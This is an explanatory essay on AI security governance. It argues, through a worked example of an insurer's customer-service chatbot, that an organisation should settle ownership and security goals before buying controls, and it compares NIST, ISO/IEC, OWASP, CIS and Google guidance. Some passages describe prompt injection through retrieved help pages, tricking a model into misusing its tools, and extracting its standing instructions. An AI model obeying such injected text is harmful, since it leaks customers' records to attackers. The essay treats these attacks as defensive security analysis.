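# Setting ownership and goals for AI security before choosing technical controls

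## What do "owner", "goal" and "control" mean when the system to be secured is an AI system?

AI security is the branch of computer security that protects AI systems against attack. These attacks include familiar ones, such as breaking into a database, and ones that work only on AI, such as hiding instructions in a document that a language model will read. An organisation can start securing an AI system by buying or building protections, or by deciding who is accountable for the system's security and what that security has to achieve. People in the field use words such as "owner", "goal" and "control" loosely, so it is hard to discuss whether the second approach is better without defining them first.

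### What there is to protect

An AI system is a model plus the data, prompts, software, tools, accounts and infrastructure around it. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, warns that security reviews become difficult when reviewers treat "the AI" as one component. A finding about the model may not hold for the application built on it.

One example is an insurer with a customer-service chatbot. The insurer rents a language model from a supplier and has trained it further on old support chats. When a customer asks a question, the software adds relevant help pages to it, and the model can call a function that looks up the customer's policy. The departments in the table are typical, but another company would divide the work differently.

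| Asset | In the insurer's chatbot | What an attacker might do | Who usually looks after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Old support chats | Read private details, or plant false examples | Customer service, data team |
| Model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | The adapted model | Copy it and practise attacks unnoticed | Data scientists, supplier |
| Prompts | The chatbot's standing instructions and customers' questions | Read or alter them | Product team |
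| Retrieved documents | Help pages and policy terms | Hide instructions in the text | Legal, marketing |
| Tools | The policy look-up function | Trick the model into misusing it | Software engineers |
| Agent accounts | The login under which the chatbot calls its tools | Borrow its privileges | IT department |
| Outputs | The chatbot's answers | Smuggle out data or malicious code | Web team, customer service |

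OWASP's *General controls*, a companion page, has a longer list of assets that includes test data, the documentation of experiments and the model's intended behaviour. An attacker who gets the chatbot to promise false payouts has damaged its intended behaviour, even if they steal nothing.

Several departments hold the assets, mostly because the assets existed before the chatbot. Marketing wrote the help pages for people to read, and customer service kept the chats as a record. The chatbot joined them into one system without changing who was responsible for each. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from a European standards body, reflects this split by defining separate roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians keep the data intact and control who may use it. One company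 can hold all three roles, and one system can have several data custodians. Some work also involves more than one role. For example, ETSI asks developers to check that the system includes the controls a data custodian specified.

### Owners, goals and controls

As a first pass, OWASP suggests drawing how data, instructions and actions flow through the system, listing the parts at each step, and writing an owner or supplier beside each part. This is a sensible inventory, but naming seven owners of parts doesn't make anyone responsible for the chatbot as a whole.

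The accountable owner is the one person who answers for the outcome and has the authority to accept or refuse a risk. At the insurer, this could be the director of customer service, who can switch the chatbot off. A responsible party is a person, team or supplier that does some of the security work, such as the IT team that issues the chatbot's account. Companies often record these roles in a RACI chart, a table showing who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. The chief information security officer (CISO), who leads the security function, might be listed as "consulted" on the chatbot's launch.

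The distinction between responsibility and accountability matters most when a supplier does the work. The division of security duties between a supplier and its customer is usually called shared responsibility. OWASP treats the supplier of a ready-made model as responsible, but not necessarily accountable, for poisoned or confidential material in its training data. The buyer has to check the contract or accept the risk. Elsewhere, OWASP defines accountability differently, as being able to show which measures one took and how one arrived at them. A team can meet this second definition by keeping thorough records, even if nobody on the team has the authority to say no.

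What the owner may accept depends on the organisation's risk appetite. The *Risk Appetite* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines this as the types and amount of risk an organisation will accept in pursuit of value. The insurer might tolerate a rude answer to a customer who goaded the chatbot into it, but no leak of medical details.

A security goal specifies what the organisation must protect, from whom and to what degree, without naming the means. One example is "No customer can obtain another customer's records". Writing it requires some idea of a threat model, a structured account of who might attack the system, how, and with what effect. Here, the attacker might be a customer who tries to persuade the chatbot to reveal a neighbour's claims.

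A control is any measure that lowers a security risk. The insurer's limit on how many questions a customer may ask per minute is a technical control, and its rule that two people approve each new tool is an organisational one. NIST's *security control* entry describes a safeguard that protects information and meets defined security requirements, so under that definition there must be a requirement before there can be a control. NIST's *security control and privacy control* entry also lists a much broader definition that includes policies and organisational structures. Under the broader definition, naming an owner is a control, and OWASP lists the assignment of responsibilities under governance controls. "Owners before controls" therefore makes sense only if "controls" means the measures someone chooses to reach a goal.

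Some risk remains whatever security measures are in place. NIST calls this *residual risk*, and somebody must accept it. For the insurer, it could be the chance that a cleverly worded message still gets the chatbot to reveal its standing instructions. The security strategy is the agreed choice of which goals come first, who pursues them and with what money. The insurer's strategy might put customer records first, with two engineers from IT and a fixed budget, and leave protection against overload until next year.

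### A goal, and a control phrased as a goal

"Deploy a prompt filter" names a means without saying what it is for. A prompt filter is software that inspects text on its way to the model and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Deploying one can be mistaken for a goal because a manager can put it in a plan and mark it complete. One way to tell a means from a goal is to ask what would count as failure. The filter item fails only if nobody installs the filter, so the insurer could complete it and still miss the records goal by showing a customer somebody else's policy.

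This is a likely outcome, because filters cannot stop prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in the text it reads. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the problem persists in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A language model has no separate channels for instructions and data; it only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. An attacker can rephrase a blocked sentence in endless ways. David C advises suspicion of any product whose seller claims to "stop" prompt injection, and recommends relying more on non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do.

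The records goal gives the insurer's engineers such an option. They can write the look-up function so that it takes the customer number from the login session and ignores any number the model supplies. Even a fully deceived model then cannot use that function to fetch another customer's policy. The goal also reveals another way records could leak, which the filter item would not have revealed. The adapted model learned from old support chats and might repeat details from them, so somebody has to strip those chats of personal data or keep them out of training.

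This confusion long predates chatbots. Firesmith (2003), in *Engineering Security Requirements*, complained that people who write requirements often confuse security requirements with the mechanisms that fulfil them, and so specify design constraints instead. The textbook chapter *Requirements Engineering for Secure Software* makes the same point about lists of passwords, firewalls and virus scanners, which are ways to meet requirements that nobody wrote down. If a contract prescribes a particular mechanism, the company has to install it, but the mechanism is still a design constraint and the company still has to write the goal.

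### AI security, AI for security and AI governance

Three activities go by similar names. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from NIST, separates securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that adversaries carry out with AI. At the insurer, protecting the chatbot is an example of the first, using a tool to sort security alerts is an example of the second, and training staff to spot AI-written scam e-mails is an example of the third. The areas overlap because the alert-sorting tool is itself an AI system that needs protection. In November 2026 NIST was still reviewing comments on the draft, and its project page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, with "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

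AI governance is wider than any of these. OWASP divides responsible AI into responsible use, performance, impartiality and security, and judges performance and impartiality by how the system behaves when nobody is attacking it. The presence of an attacker is therefore a workable test of whether a problem is a security problem. The insurer has a quality problem if its chatbot invents a refund rule unprompted, but a security problem if a fraudster plants the rule in a help page. If the chatbot serves some ethnic groups worse than others, the problem is fairness. Legality is a separate matter. OWASP notes that the EU's AI Act does not cover the protection of company secrets, so a chatbot could comply with the Act and still leak them.

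AI governance and AI security overlap. Human oversight and tight limits on what a model may do reduce the harm from both its mistakes and attacks, and an OWASP-style governance programme covers both the risks posed by AI and the risks to it. A commentary in SC Media, a trade publication, argues that AI governance is a security capability because decisions such as who approved a use of AI and who owns its risks come before any technical control. That is true, but reviewing a chatbot for fairness does not make a committee responsible for its security. When a survey asks who "owns AI" or "leads on AI and security", respondents may have any of these activities in mind, in which case the percentages are weak evidence of who is responsible for protecting the system.

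### Why AI makes ownership and goals harder to settle

Testers can measure how a model behaves but cannot prove it will behave correctly. Suppose they send the insurer's chatbot 1,000 attack messages and none succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops below 5% only once *p* exceeds about 0.3%, so the result is compatible with about 30 leaks in every 10,000 attempts. This estimate holds only for messages like the ones the testers sent, and a real attacker will look for different ones. OWASP therefore wants testers to record the data, threat model, model version, configuration and context with every result.

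Programmers rarely prove ordinary software correct either, but they can write it in ways that rule out many known vulnerabilities. In SQL injection, a decades-old attack on websites, the attacker types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing input to the database strictly as data. David C sees no equivalent for prompt injection and doubts there will be one. Megas and colleagues observe more broadly that AI behaviour is harder to predict than that of other computer systems, and that some vulnerabilities are inherent in the model or its training data.

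This means that an absolute goal ("no customer can...") has to depend on parts outside the model, such as the look-up function. Whoever sets a goal that depends on the model's own behaviour has to say how much failure is tolerable. The owner's signature also matters more, since ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

The other difficulty is that the system keeps changing. OWASP says that updating the model, a prompt, a retrieval source, a tool, a policy or a threshold can invalidate earlier evidence. ETSI says developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. At the insurer, the supplier may replace the model, marketing may add a page of customer reviews to the retrieved documents, and an engineer may give the chatbot a tool that issues refunds. Each could do this without thinking of it as a security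 decision. But the reviews let strangers put text in front of the model, and with the refund tool a successful injection can cost the company money. Unless one person hears of all three changes and can order a retest, the company will keep relying on test results from an earlier version of the system.

Agentic AI, which takes actions without a person approving each one, makes both difficulties worse. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), listed "accountability gaps" and privilege escalation among the new cybersecurity risks when it announced joint guidance on agentic AI with agencies from four other countries.

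### The claim

The claim under examination is that an organisation should name an accountable owner for its AI system, agree security goals with that person, then select controls that serve the goals, and repeat the sequence as the system changes.

The claim is about the order in which a company acquires an owner, goals and controls. Evidence that secure organisations have all three would not be enough to support it, because a company could acquire them in any order. The claim is also about selecting controls, and a new system usually starts with some already in place. The insurer's chatbot will inherit baseline controls, the small set of protections that every system gets without a separate risk analysis, before anyone has written a goal for it.

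## Why settle ownership and goals first, and which controls should not wait?

The idea of settling owners and goals before controls is older than AI security. It appears in two widely used documents on ordinary information security, one written for US federal agencies and one for organisations of any kind. Both are less strict about the order than their tables of contents suggest.

### The rule in ordinary information security

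NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37 Revision 2, 2018) sets out how US federal agencies must manage the risks of their computer systems. NIST encourages companies to use it too. The framework has seven steps: prepare, categorise each system by the harm its loss would do, select controls, implement them, assess whether they work, authorise the system to run, and monitor it. The 2018 revision added the Prepare step.

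In the Prepare step, the agency first assigns specific people to manage risk. Its head then sets a risk strategy, which includes how much risk the agency will tolerate. Next, the agency assesses risk across the organisation, using current information about threats. It categorises individual systems and selects their controls after that.

One of the roles, the authorizing official, is an accountable owner. Only this official can accept a risk, and they may not delegate that decision, although NIST lets people delegate most other tasks. NIST's "system owner" helps assemble the evidence for the decision and must be a different person, because holding both roles for the same system would be a conflict of interest.

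NIST gives several reasons for preparing first. Without preparation, security work can cost too much, need too many specialists and still produce ineffective solutions. The people who run systems also need executives to tell them what limits apply when they choose controls. For example, the insurer's engineers can only guess where to put their effort if they don't know whether the company considers a rude answer worse than a leaked claim. Preparation also lets systems share controls. If ten systems need a login service, the agency can build one that all ten inherit. It also directs money to the assets that most need protection. These reasons are plausible, but NIST bases them on how organisations work and cites no comparison between agencies that prepared and agencies that didn't.

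After Prepare, the first step, NIST allows agencies to carry out the remaining steps out of sequence, for example when a team develops software in short cycles. Even within Prepare, one optional task (ranking systems that have the same impact level) can only happen after the agency has categorised those systems. Prepare also includes identifying the controls that many systems will share, so an agency can have controls ready before anyone has analysed a particular system. Agencies still settle roles and risk tolerance early, and the last act before a system goes into operation is still the authorizing official's explicit acceptance of the risk.

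NIST designed the framework to be technology-neutral, so that an agency can keep the same process for a new kind of system and change only the controls. Its examples are cloud services, weapons systems and mobile devices. Language models are unpredictable, which affects the evidence the authorizing official receives, but someone still has to weigh that evidence.

The other document is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), commonly known as ISO/IEC 27001. It sets requirements for an information security management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation manages security. Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to establish a security policy, make sure that objectives exist and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 covers planning, including risk assessment and objectives. Annex A, at the end, lists the controls.

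According to the introduction, the order of the requirements does not imply the order in which to implement them, so this layout alone doesn't show that leadership should be settled before controls. The inputs each requirement needs are better evidence. Under clause 6, an organisation sets criteria for accepting risk, identifies its risks and an owner for each, and compares the risks with the criteria. It then decides how to treat the risks and determines which controls it needs. It looks at Annex A only after that, to check that it hasn't overlooked a necessary control. The risk owners then approve the plan and accept the residual risk. An organisation can't compare risks with criteria it hasn't set, so it has to set the criteria before it chooses controls.

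The ISO/IEC standard also treats the two kinds of requirement differently. A company can leave out an Annex A control if it justifies the exclusion, but it cannot claim conformity if it leaves out any requirement in clauses 4 to 10, which include leadership and roles. An insurer could therefore conform without a particular Annex A control, but only if it had assigned responsibility for security.

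A company may not be able to write its objectives in full until it has considered its controls, because objectives have to take account of the results of risk assessment and risk treatment. The insurer's directors can decide early that leaking medical details is unacceptable, but a measurable objective, such as closing every reported leak within a day, depends on what the chosen controls can detect.

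### The argument, one premise at a time

A control's value depends on the loss it prevents. If an attack has a probability *p* of succeeding in a given year without the control and *q* with it, a success would cost the company *L*, and the control costs *c* a year, then the control is worth (*p* − *q*)*L* − *c* a year. For example, a prompt filter might cost the insurer £20,000 a year and lower the chance of a successful attack from 20% to 10%. If a successful attacker could take claims files, at a loss of £500,000 to the insurer, the filter prevents £50,000 of expected loss a year and is worth buying. If the worst outcome is an embarrassing screenshot that costs the insurer £5,000, the same filter prevents only £500 a year and is not worth buying. A vendor may have evidence about *q*, but *L* depends on what the insurer has connected to the chatbot.

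Nobody knows these probabilities well, especially for a new kind of attack, and attackers change their methods once a filter is in place. But the premise doesn't depend on precise figures. A company that has no idea what it could lose cannot tell good controls from useless ones, no matter how carefully it measures them.

The next premise is that only someone with authority can decide which losses are tolerable. An engineer can estimate what a leak would cost. But deciding whether the insurer may accept a 1% yearly chance of leaking medical details in return for shorter phone queues means weighing customers' privacy against the company's convenience. The law will rule out some answers, and someone has to choose among the rest.

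Engineers often make these choices themselves, usually through default settings and because nobody else has decided. But an engineer's choice is easy to overturn. If an engineer blocks the chatbot from reading medical files and the sales director complains, the block will probably be removed unless someone with enough authority has said that it stays.

The last premise is that a control decays without an owner. Somebody has to update the filter's rules and read the alerts. Suppose the insurer's monitoring software detects at two in the morning that the chatbot is looking up 400 policies an hour, and e-mails a project mailbox whose members have all left the project. The software has worked, but the records still leak because nobody reads the alert. *AI Directives and AI Strategy Development* (Sullivan, 2026), written for the security consultancy TrustedSec, therefore advises organisations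 to define which AI events matter for security, which need escalation, and which should go to privacy, legal or business-owner review.

Some controls depend on an owner more than others. Filters and alerts need constant attention, but a look-up function tied to the login session keeps working unattended until someone rewrites it. An organisation that doubts it can find good owners therefore has a reason to prefer limits built into the design.

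A company therefore needs a goal and an owner before it can judge whether a control is worth having, and it needs an owner to keep the control working. But some controls might be worth having under any goal the company could plausibly choose, so they may not have to wait.

### When those who can protect a system do not bear the loss

The argument so far assumes that the person in charge wants to prevent the loss. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson questioned that assumption, arguing that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology.

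The main example is fraud at cash machines. When a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security than European banks. Anderson's general rule is to expect problems wherever the party who could protect a system is not the party who suffers when it fails.

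These countries differed in more than their rules on disputed withdrawals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of liability. It is still evidence against the view that security is mainly a matter of buying enough controls, because the banks that spent more got less for it. It supports settling ownership first better than it supports settling goals first. US banks had a reason to care about security because the burden of proof fell on them, which is a matter of accountability. Anderson doesn't mention whether they had written any security goals.

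Similar gaps can exist inside a company. At the insurer, the product team gets credit for launching the chatbot on time, while the legal department and customers have to deal with a leak. The model's supplier is best placed to fix the model but loses little from the insurer's leak unless the contract makes it liable. Naming an owner on a RACI chart doesn't close these gaps. If the director of customer service earns a bonus for shorter phone queues and loses nothing when incidents happen, the director will tend to accept too much risk, and being the named owner gives the director formal authority to do so. An owner needs to bear some of the loss, for example by having the cost of an incident come out of the department's budget.

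Some losses fall on people outside the company, and appointing someone inside it cannot fix that. Anderson gives the example of medical payment systems that insurers pay for instead of hospitals, which fail to protect patients' privacy whenever it conflicts with the insurer's wish to collect information about its clients. Similarly, when attackers flood a website with traffic from thousands of hijacked home computers, the computers' owners might spend $100 on protecting themselves but would hardly spend $1 to protect Amazon. The economist Hal Varian proposed charging the damage to the operators of the networks the traffic comes from, who could then press their users to install protection. In such cases, someone outside the organisation, usually a legislator or a court, has to decide who pays before the organisation has much reason to set the right goals.

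### How companies come to buy tools first

Companies often buy a product before settling owners and goals, partly because they are under pressure to deploy. Sullivan reports that clients commonly arrive with an order to adopt AI and no idea where to begin. The order often comes before anyone has defined the business problem, the ownership or the plan. Security staff tend to hear about the project after the business has picked a product, when they can only object or look for something to add. Anderson described the same pressure in the software industry of the 1990s, whose philosophy was to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Anderson thought this perfectly rational in markets where the first company to attract users tends to keep them.

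Vendors add to the pressure. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) is a US non-profit that publishes a widely used list of controls. Its *Establishing Essential Cyber Hygiene Version 8.1* uses "the Fog of More" to describe the mass of marketplace claims and regulatory demands that overwhelms defenders. Buyers also have trouble telling good products from bad ones. Anderson explains why this matters with an example from the economist George Akerlof. A used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers who expect an even chance of a good car will offer $2,000. At that price nobody sells a good car, so buyers learn to expect bad ones and the price falls to $1,000. Anderson thought something similar happens with security products.

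Independent certificates would help if evaluators had no reason to please vendors. But under the evaluation scheme that Anderson criticised, the vendor paid for the evaluation and could shop around for the most lenient evaluator. A goal gives the buyer a better test. For example, an insurer that wants to stop customers from obtaining one another's records can ask a vendor to show that its filter resists such attempts when connected to the insurer's own look-up function.

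Budgets also encourage managers to buy controls before settling ownership and goals. A manager with money left in December can buy a licence by the end of the year, but can't use the money to make three directors agree about medical records. A purchase is also visible. EXIN, which sells a certification in AI security, says that when executives find out their organisation runs more AI than they thought, their instinct is to buy a tool, write a policy or run a scan. Anderson adds that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from big-name suppliers, because this lowers their chance of getting fired when something goes wrong.

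As a result, the insurer could end up with three filters inspecting the same messages, one from the model's supplier, one bundled with its cloud service and one that the security team bought, while nobody has restricted the account that the chatbot uses to call its tools. NIST lists unnecessary redundancy among the effects of poor preparation. Each filter would also produce its own alerts, which nobody would be responsible for handling.

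The most serious result may be that the company protects the wrong systems. According to EXIN, organisations that start with controls end up protecting the systems that were easiest to find, which are not necessarily the riskiest. Everyone knows about the insurer's chatbot because it has a web page and a launch date, but the company may not know that a claims handler is pasting medical reports into a public chatbot to get summaries. The company could spend its whole AI security budget on its own chatbot without affecting what the claims handler does.

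EXIN and TrustedSec both earn money from helping organisations plan, so their stories about organisations that failed to plan warrant some scepticism. Both draw on professional experience, but neither gives figures for how often this happens. The pattern is still believable because the incentives Anderson described would produce it even among competent people.

### Objections to waiting

A critic could fairly object to setting goals first, because some goals depend on knowing the threats. The insurer's director can forbid leaks of customer records without having heard of prompt injection. But the director will probably not think to limit the chatbot's running costs until somebody explains that an attacker can run up the bill by flooding it with long messages. NIST and ISO/IEC both allow for this by having organisations update their risk assessments and objectives as they learn more.

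On the other hand, a company that waits for a complete list of threats will never have one. Anderson imagines a large program with a million bugs. A defender who has found 100,000 of them has only a 10% chance of having found the bug that an attacker is using. Losses are easier to list, because the insurer knows what it holds even if it doesn't know how someone might steal it. The objection therefore rules out finishing the goals first, but the insurer can still set a rough goal, look at the threats, and then improve the goal before any major purchase.

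Delay is a more practical worry. Settling ownership can turn into committee work, and preparation tends to grow. Sullivan recommends analyzing outside pressures and internal strengths and weaknesses, imagining plausible futures, building a threat model, writing policies and doing a gap analysis. This may be reasonable for a company still deciding whether to use AI, but a company whose chatbot is already answering customers remains exposed during the months the analysis takes.

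CIS (2025) recalls in version 8.1 of its Critical Security Controls that it used to present the controls as a sequence, with the first six as basic hygiene. Small firms struggled with some of the early controls and never reached later ones, such as the backups they would need to recover from ransomware. CIS concluded that the sequence was too simplistic and replaced it. This example concerns the order of controls, so it isn't direct evidence about putting ownership first, but the mechanism would be the same. When people have to finish one step before starting the next, they may never reach the last ones.

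Suppose the owner needs *w* weeks to settle the goals, and installing a control now would reduce the expected loss by *r* pounds a week until then. There is a probability *d* that the finished goals will make the control pointless, which would waste *m* pounds. If the goals do call for the control, the company would have had to pay for it anyway. Installing it now is worthwhile if *wr* is greater than *dm*.

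If the wait is six weeks and two controls would each prevent £1,000 of expected loss a week, *wr* is £6,000 for each. Adding a login check to the look-up function costs £2,000 of an engineer's time, and there is perhaps a 5% chance that the owner won't want it. The expected waste is £100, so the engineer should start today. A three-year contract for the prompt filter costs £60,000, and there may be a 40% chance that the owner would rather spend the money elsewhere. The expected waste is £24,000, so the contract should wait. These figures are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them. The system's status also matters a lot. Before the chatbot launches, no outsider can attack it through the website, so *r* is close to zero. There is little reason to hurry, and the company can hold back the launch.

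Organisations can also avoid committees. NIST allows one person to fill several roles, as long as nobody authorises a system they own. A managing director could name an owner for the chatbot in a single e-mail. Agreeing on the goals is usually the slow part, and the owner can make interim decisions in the meantime.

Unapproved AI is a harder problem for the claim, because a company can't name an owner for a system it doesn't know about. EXIN mentions employees who paste company data into their own tools, a model that a product team set up last quarter, and AI features in software that nobody had flagged. SC Media's commentary also calls visibility one of the first responsibilities of AI governance, and notes that firms with excellent inventories of hardware and suppliers often don't know how their staff use AI.

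This objection is at least partly right. An organization has to find its AI systems before it can appoint owners for them, and the search is itself a control in the broad sense. But someone still has to run the search and decide what to do with the results. Suppose the insurer discovers 60 claims handlers using a public chatbot. Blocking it overnight would stop the leak of medical reports, but it would also slow down claims, and some handlers might switch to their phones, where the company can't monitor them. Telling handlers at once to keep customers' details out of the chatbot takes little effort and is easy to defend. Someone with authority over both the claims department and its risks should decide whether to ban the tool, replace it or pay for a private version.

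### A baseline as a borrowed risk analysis

The remaining objection is that some measures are cheap and nearly always right, so debating them wastes time. The CIS Controls are a good example of how to act on this. They consist of 153 safeguards in three cumulative "implementation groups", and CIS says every enterprise should start with the first. Safeguards in that group have to be workable for firms with little security expertise, and are meant to stop attacks that don't target anyone in particular.

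CIS chose the safeguards by studying attacks. In the first version of its method, CIS used Verizon's annual data breach report and reports from the information-sharing centre for US state and local governments to identify the five most important types of attack. It then broke these down into the techniques attackers use and analysed what each safeguard does against them. CIS also tries to keep out measures that are merely "good things to do".

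The baseline rests on goals and a threat model that CIS worked out once for everybody. A small firm can skip its own analysis because most firms want to keep running and avoid losing their financial data, and most face the same automated attacks. CIS's analysis becomes less reliable the more a firm differs from the ones CIS had in mind.

The baseline also includes ownership tasks. The first safeguard is an inventory of devices, and CIS wants it to record each device's owner, department and approval status. Another safeguard in the first group is a process for managing data that covers who owns the data, how sensitive it is and how long to keep it. If a firm still needs software that its maker no longer supports, it has to document an exception and its acceptance of the residual risk, so even the simplest tier needs somebody who can accept a risk. A firm doesn't have to finish this work before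 it starts on access permissions and encryption, because the ownership tasks and the technical measures are on the same list.

The first group is a minimum for the insurer, which has medical claims on file and so belongs in one of the higher groups. CIS intends the first group for small and medium-sized firms whose data is not very sensitive and mainly concerns employees and finances. It places firms that hold sensitive client information in the second group and reserves the third for firms that must withstand targeted attacks by sophisticated adversaries.

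The attack data behind the CIS safeguards describes conventional breaches, and CIS mentions AI only as one of the developments it is watching while it works on version 9. Restricting access to the claims database will limit what a deceived chatbot can reach, but inventories and laptop encryption won't prevent the deception. An AI baseline therefore has to extend the CIS model by analogy, with less evidence to support it.

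### What may go in at once

As a working rule, a team may install a control before the goals are settled if almost any goal the owner might choose would require it, existing staff can run it, it would be easy to remove later, and one named person handles its output. Five measures meet these conditions for most AI systems, though each includes a part that should wait.

| Measure | What can go in now | What waits for the owner |
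|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of AI tools, the data each can reach and a contact person for each | Which tools to keep, replace or ban |
| Access control | Removal of permissions the system has never used; login checks on its tools | Who needs to see what, and any exceptions |
| Logging | Who used the system, when, and which tools it called | Whether to store full conversations, and for how long |
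| Spending limit | A cap well above normal use, with a warning before it | What should happen when the system reaches the cap |
| Off switch | The switch itself, and a named person and deputy who may use it | When to restart, and which outages the business can bear |

The inventory is the easiest to defend because it commits the company to nothing, and it doesn't require a special product. CIS suggests tracking down devices through sources such as single sign-on records and purchase orders, which could also reveal AI subscriptions.

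Logging needs care because customers will tell the insurer's chatbot about their illnesses. A complete record of every conversation would be a new store of medical data, and possibly a more attractive target for attackers than the chatbot. Sullivan advises against collecting every interaction indefinitely, and suggests that a low-risk internal tool may need only basic logs of usage, access and policy. The company can often get these by extending monitoring software it already has. A system that can take actions needs much more logging.

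A spending limit caps the bill if someone floods the chatbot with requests or an agent gets stuck in a loop. It also lets an attacker take the chatbot offline by using up the budget. At the insurer, an outage would be a nuisance, because customers could still phone. If the same model sorted emergency calls, an outage could do more harm than a large bill, and the team should install only the spending warning until someone has decided whether to use a hard cap.

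Of the five controls, the off switch is the least useful without an owner. An engineer can build one in a day, but an engineer who isn't sure they are allowed to use it will spend the first hour of an attack looking for someone to ask. Naming the person who may use it, and promising not to punish them for a false alarm, can't wait until the other ownership questions are settled.

Known security flaws should not wait either. NIST accepts that a team may fix some problems immediately if it can do so quickly, easily and with existing resources. This is only a partial precedent, because NIST allows it at the assessment stage, when roles and risk tolerance should already exist. But the same reasoning applies before those are settled. If a tester finds that the chatbot's look-up function accepts any customer number, no plausible goal would justify leaving it that way until goals are agreed.

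The filter contract fails the test because it is expensive to undo. Recording full conversations fails because it would create a new risk that nobody has accepted. A general ban on AI tools fails because reasonable owners would disagree about whether to have one.

Even after a system passes the test, NIST's framework requires somebody to accept the remaining risk before it starts operating. A team that has installed all five measures may be tempted to treat them as a substitute for that acceptance. For a system that is already live, the managing director can prevent this by setting an end date for the interim arrangements. If nobody has taken ownership of the chatbot and accepted its risks by then, the person with the off switch shuts it down.

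## Which AI security frameworks tell an organisation to start with roles and purpose?

Since 2023, Google, NIST, ISO/IEC and OWASP have each published AI guidance that puts people and purposes ahead of controls. They disagree about whom an organisation must name, when it should write its goals and how strictly it should follow the order. The order of topics in a document is weak evidence of the order it recommends for the work, as ISO/IEC 27001 showed. A better test is what the insurer would know, and who would have a say, by the time it picked a control for its chatbot.

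### Google's nine groups

Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach* is a 2023 guide to applying the company's Secure AI Framework (SAIF). In the first of its four steps, an organisation works out which business problem the AI will solve and what data the model needs. Google expects the organisation to choose its policies and controls based on the answers. For example, a model that summarises an analyst's report raises fewer issues than one that predicts credit risk, where consumer protection law may apply. Security needs also differ between a model that takes text from the public and one used for trading stocks, and between a bought model and one the organisation trained itself.

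In this step, the insurer would establish that strangers can type into the chatbot, that the chatbot can reach policy records, and that the model comes from a supplier. These facts affect which controls are useful, and the insurer can learn them without buying anything.

Step 2 is to assemble a team to consider security, privacy and compliance from the start. Google lists nine groups that might join: business use case owners, security, cloud engineering, risk and audit, privacy, legal, data science, development, and responsible AI and ethics. In step 3 the team gets a primer on how developers build AI models and what the models can and cannot do, so that the lawyers and managers can judge the risks too.

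The team reaches controls in step 4, where it applies the six "core elements" of SAIF:

- extend existing security foundations to AI
- extend detection and response to cover attacks on AI
- automate defences
- make controls consistent across the organisation
- adapt controls through testing and feedback
- put the risks of AI in the context of the surrounding business processes

The team chooses controls mainly under the first element. It lists the organisation's existing controls, checks which suit the AI use, plans how to fill the gaps, and then measures whether the controls lower the risk. By this point the team knows what the system is for, so Google's guide supports settling purpose before choosing controls.

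Google's guide gives less support to naming an owner. The director of customer service would presumably join the insurer's team as a business use case owner, but Google gives that group no more authority than the other eight. Suppose the privacy team wants to delete conversations after a day, and the security team wants to keep them for a year to investigate attacks. The insurer's team can't settle the argument unless someone has given one member the power to decide, which the guide doesn't tell the organisation to do. Google wants humans to make important decisions, such as what counts as a threat, but doesn't specify which humans. It asks for clear roles and responsibilities only under the sixth element, in a passage about keeping an inventory of models.

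The four steps don't include setting security goals. The closest item is the last one under the sixth element, where the organisation matches its AI uses to its risk tolerances. Google's example is that AI used for decisions in healthcare or finance will probably need heavier security than AI used in marketing. Google describes the six elements as levers and doesn't intend them to be applied in chronological order, so a team could do this matching first. But Google doesn't tell it to, even though the gap analysis under the first element depends on the result. The insurer's team might find that it has no prompt filter and record this as a gap. Whether filling the gap is worth £20,000 a year depends on how much loss the company will tolerate, which the team may not discuss until the end.

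Google also warns that overlapping tools and frameworks add cost and complexity. It recommends standardising on a few of them, which a company could do before or after setting its goals.

Google has since launched a website, SAIF.Google, with a collection of risks and controls and a self-assessment that reports the risks a practitioner may face. It also formed the Coalition for Secure AI, whose founding members include Anthropic, Cisco, IBM, Intel, Nvidia and PayPal. In 2025 Google extended SAIF to AI agents and set the principle that every agent must have well-defined human controllers. This comes closer to ownership, but a controller is someone whose instructions the agent follows, and an employee could control an agent without having the authority to accept the risk of running it. The website still gives the original four steps in a shorter form, again without an accountable owner.

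### Whether governing is a first step

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), usually called the AI RMF, is voluntary and covers bias and physical harm as well as attacks. It groups the outcomes an organisation should achieve under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. According to *AI Governance Frameworks* (2026), an article by Secure Controls Framework, which publishes a free catalogue of controls, Govern includes setting up accountability structures, assigning roles for AI risk and connecting that risk to the organisation's wider risk management. Map covers identifying AI systems and classifying them by risk and context. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers responding when something goes wrong.

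In NIST's own text, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk under Govern. Under Map, the organisation records what it wants from the system and how much risk it will tolerate. Under Manage, it decides whether to go ahead with the system and how to respond to the most important risks. An organisation that worked through the functions in turn would therefore assign roles first, then set purposes and tolerances, then measure, and finally respond, which is close to the order in the claim under examination.

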